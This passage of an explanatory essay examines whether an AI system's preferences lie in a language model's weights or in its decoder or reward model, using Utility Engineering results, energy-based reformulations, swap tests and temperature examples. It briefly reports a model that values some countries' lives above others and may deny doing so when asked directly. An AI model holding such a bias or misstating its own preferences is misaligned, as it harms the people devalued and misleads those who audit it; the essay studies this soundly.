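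Linear functions of a model's internal activations also predicted its utilities, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. The network therefore contains information about the ranking. To show that this information drives the choices, researchers would have to alter it and see the choices change.

The most quotable results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of $N$ lives in each country and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A logarithmic curve can turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate. If $a$ were 0.2 for both countries, a tenfold exchange rate would correspond to a utility gap of only $0.2 \ln 10 \approx 0.46$. If each utility had a variance of 0.5, a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. This would still be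 an objectionable bias, but "ten for one" suggests a firmer preference than 68% does.

Such rankings may not be stable. If researchers present the options in both orders, a model that always answers "A" picks each option half of the time and so looks indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's test with identical options showed that this happens. Larger models in *Utility Engineering* were more consistent across versions of a question, which suggests that the problem shrinks with scale. A stronger reason for doubt is Chawla and colleagues' finding that several orderings often fit a model's choices better than one noisy ordering. A single utility function may therefore represent an average ranking that no individual answer follows.

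The preferences a model expresses also depend on the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues report that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when someone asks it directly. To compare the models' political views with people's, they also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various US politicians, so the same weights produced many rankings. A defender of the predictor view could say that the ranking in the main experiment belongs to one more character, the assistant. This reply is weak for an aligned model, because if the assistant appears whenever nobody asks for another character, users encounter its preferences by default, and those preferences come from the weights.

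### Many divisions of the same output

Suppose a system recommends the train 90% of the time. The language model may strongly favour the train, or the reward may, and the output can't distinguish these cases. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, express the reason in terms of energy-based models, which give each complete text a score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution has this form:

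$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(R(x,y) + \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reward $R$ and the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ affect the result only through their sum. Raising the log-probability of a text by one and lowering its reward by one leaves the output unchanged. If the reward depends only on the means of travel, each of these combinations recommends the train 90% of the time:

| Reference model's probability of the train | Reward for the train minus reward for the plane |
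|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 1.79 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | −2.40 |

In the last row, the reward favours the plane, although the system nearly always recommends the train.

A similar ambiguity exists within a single network. One might expect a model that predicts the next token to rank only next tokens, while an energy-based model ranks finished texts. Blondel and colleagues prove that any distribution of either kind has an exact equivalent of the other kind. To convert scores for finished texts into scores for tokens, they work backwards from the end. The score of a token is its immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the text that it leads to:

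$$q(s,v) = r(s,v) + V(s \oplus v), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{u} \exp\big(q(s,u)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $s \oplus v$ is that text with token $v$ added, and a token that ends the text has no value term. Suppose the first train wording has a score of 1 and the other four Lyon texts have 0. In the equivalent next-token model, the score of the first word takes account of every way the text could end. "Train" therefore has a score of $\ln(e + 1 + 1) \approx 1.55$ and "plane" has a score of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the model begins with "train" 70% of the time.

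This is a form of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* connects sampling to search for the best outcome by noting that the equation's sum over continuations becomes a maximum as the temperature approaches zero. In this limit, "train" in the example would have a value of 1, the score of its best wording, and "plane" a value of 0.

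The conversion also works in reverse. Subtracting the value of the next state from each token score gives a reward for which the model is already optimal, even if its weights are random. The theorem shows that next-token prediction can in principle express a plan, but not that any trained network has one. The exact conversion requires a calculation for every possible partial text, so real training can only approximate it.

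Someone who sees only the output distribution can't tell whether a preference comes from the model, the decoder or both. But a developer usually has access to the separate parts and can compare their contributions. In best-of-n, for example, the language model and the reward model are separate files, and replacing one has different effects from replacing the other.

### A swap test

To test whether a preference comes from the model, the decoder or both, researchers can change the decoder while keeping the model fixed, then change the model while keeping the decoder fixed, and see which change alters the ranking in the output. For this purpose, a reward model that selects among samples counts as part of the decoder.

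Take two base models, one that recommends the train 60% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time, and two reward models, one favouring each means of travel. These are the percentages of answers that recommend the train:

| Language model | Reward favours | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% train | Train | 60 | 84 | over 99.9 |
| 60% train | Plane | 60 | 36 | under 0.1 |
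| 30% train | Train | 30 | 51 | 99.7 |
| 30% train | Plane | 30 | 9 | under 0.1 |

With one sample, only the language model matters. With two, changing either model makes a large difference. With 16, the recommendation follows the reward model almost regardless of the language model, so the ranking belongs to the reward model. The test therefore shows how much each model matters, which depends on $n$. It works only for texts that both language models produce reasonably often.

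Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment was half of such a test, since reversing the guide reversed the tone of GPT-2's writing while its weights stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues came close to running the other half. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly and asked the original and fine-tuned models the same kind of forced-choice questions. Agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so the ranking changed with the weights. In free answers, however, the model picked its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% after. For a model of this size, a ranking from forced choices poorly predicts its answers in other formats.

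Plain sampling adds no ranking of its own, so a developer can locate an aligned model's preference by comparing its output under plain sampling with its output under other decoders and with the base model's output. If the aligned model recommends the train under plain sampling, greedy decoding and beam search, and the base model doesn't under any of them, the ranking belongs to the aligned weights. The ranking may have originated in a reward model during training, but the test shows where it is now, which is what a developer needs to know to change it.

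Temperature alone is a weak version of the test, because it never reverses the order of two one-letter answers. It can nevertheless separate two kinds of lean. Imagine two models that both choose the train 62.5% of the time when researchers average over the order of the options. One gives it 62.5% in either order. The other gives it 95% when the train comes first and 30% when it comes second:

| Temperature | No effect of order | Strong effect of order |
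|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 57.6% |
| 0.25 | 88.5% | 51.6% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature strengthens the preference of the model that is unaffected by option order. The other model loses its preference and ends up always choosing the first option.

The swap test gives no clear answer when a model judges its own outputs, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24, because replacing the model changes both the proposals and the judgements. A researcher could use separate models to propose and judge steps, and the final choice would probably follow the judge's ranking. But when one network does both, the same weights produce one ranking in the model's probabilities and another in its judgements, and the test doesn't establish either as the model's real preference.

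Swapping parts also can't trace the empty translations to the model or the decoder alone, because changing either one removes them. In this case, the claim that only the combination acts is literally correct. A customer who can only send prompts to a finished product can't swap either part, so for that customer the ambiguity in Blondel and colleagues' formula remains.

### Whether the ranking was already there

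The order that puts an empty translation above every other text was in the probabilities before anybody ran an exact search, just as a phone book contains a longest surname before anybody looks for it. The order became a ranking of better and worse translations only when a decoder used it as one. Plain sampling isn't guided by this order, so the working definition doesn't count the order as a preference.

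In the self-judging case, by contrast, GPT-4's ability to recognise a hopeless step was in its weights before the search used it. But the model often wrote such steps anyway, so the search uncovered an ability to judge steps, which it turned into a preference by using those judgements to choose between them.

A small lean is harder to classify. When greedy decoding turns a 55% lean towards the train into a fixed recommendation, it makes the choice look certain, but the model's probabilities had already ranked the train first. The 55% itself could mean several things. The model may have a mild preference for trains. It may be unsure which option is right, in which case the 55% is its degree of belief in the train, as minimum Bayes risk decoding assumes. Or it may be unsure who is writing, with 55% of its probability on people who always take the train and 45% on people who always fly.

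The formula in *Utility Engineering* would give the same result for all of these cases, with the train's mean utility above the plane's by about 0.13 standard deviations of the difference in utility. Asking about more than one trip can help distinguish them. Suppose the model recommends a way to reach Lyon and then, in the same text, a way to reach Marseille. If it has a mild preference for the train and chooses independently for each trip, it recommends the train for both about 30% of the time ($0.55^2$). If it is imitating either a traveller who always takes the train or one who always takes the plane, it recommends the train for both 55% of the time.

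Another check is to add information to the prompt. If the probability of recommending the train reflected uncertainty about the writer, a sentence identifying the writer as a railway enthusiast should raise it close to 100%. If it reflected an estimate of which journey would work, news of a rail strike should lower it. Neither check is decisive, because a model with a mild preference might also recommend the train more often to an enthusiast, and it might repeat "train" for Marseille only because the word already appears in the text.
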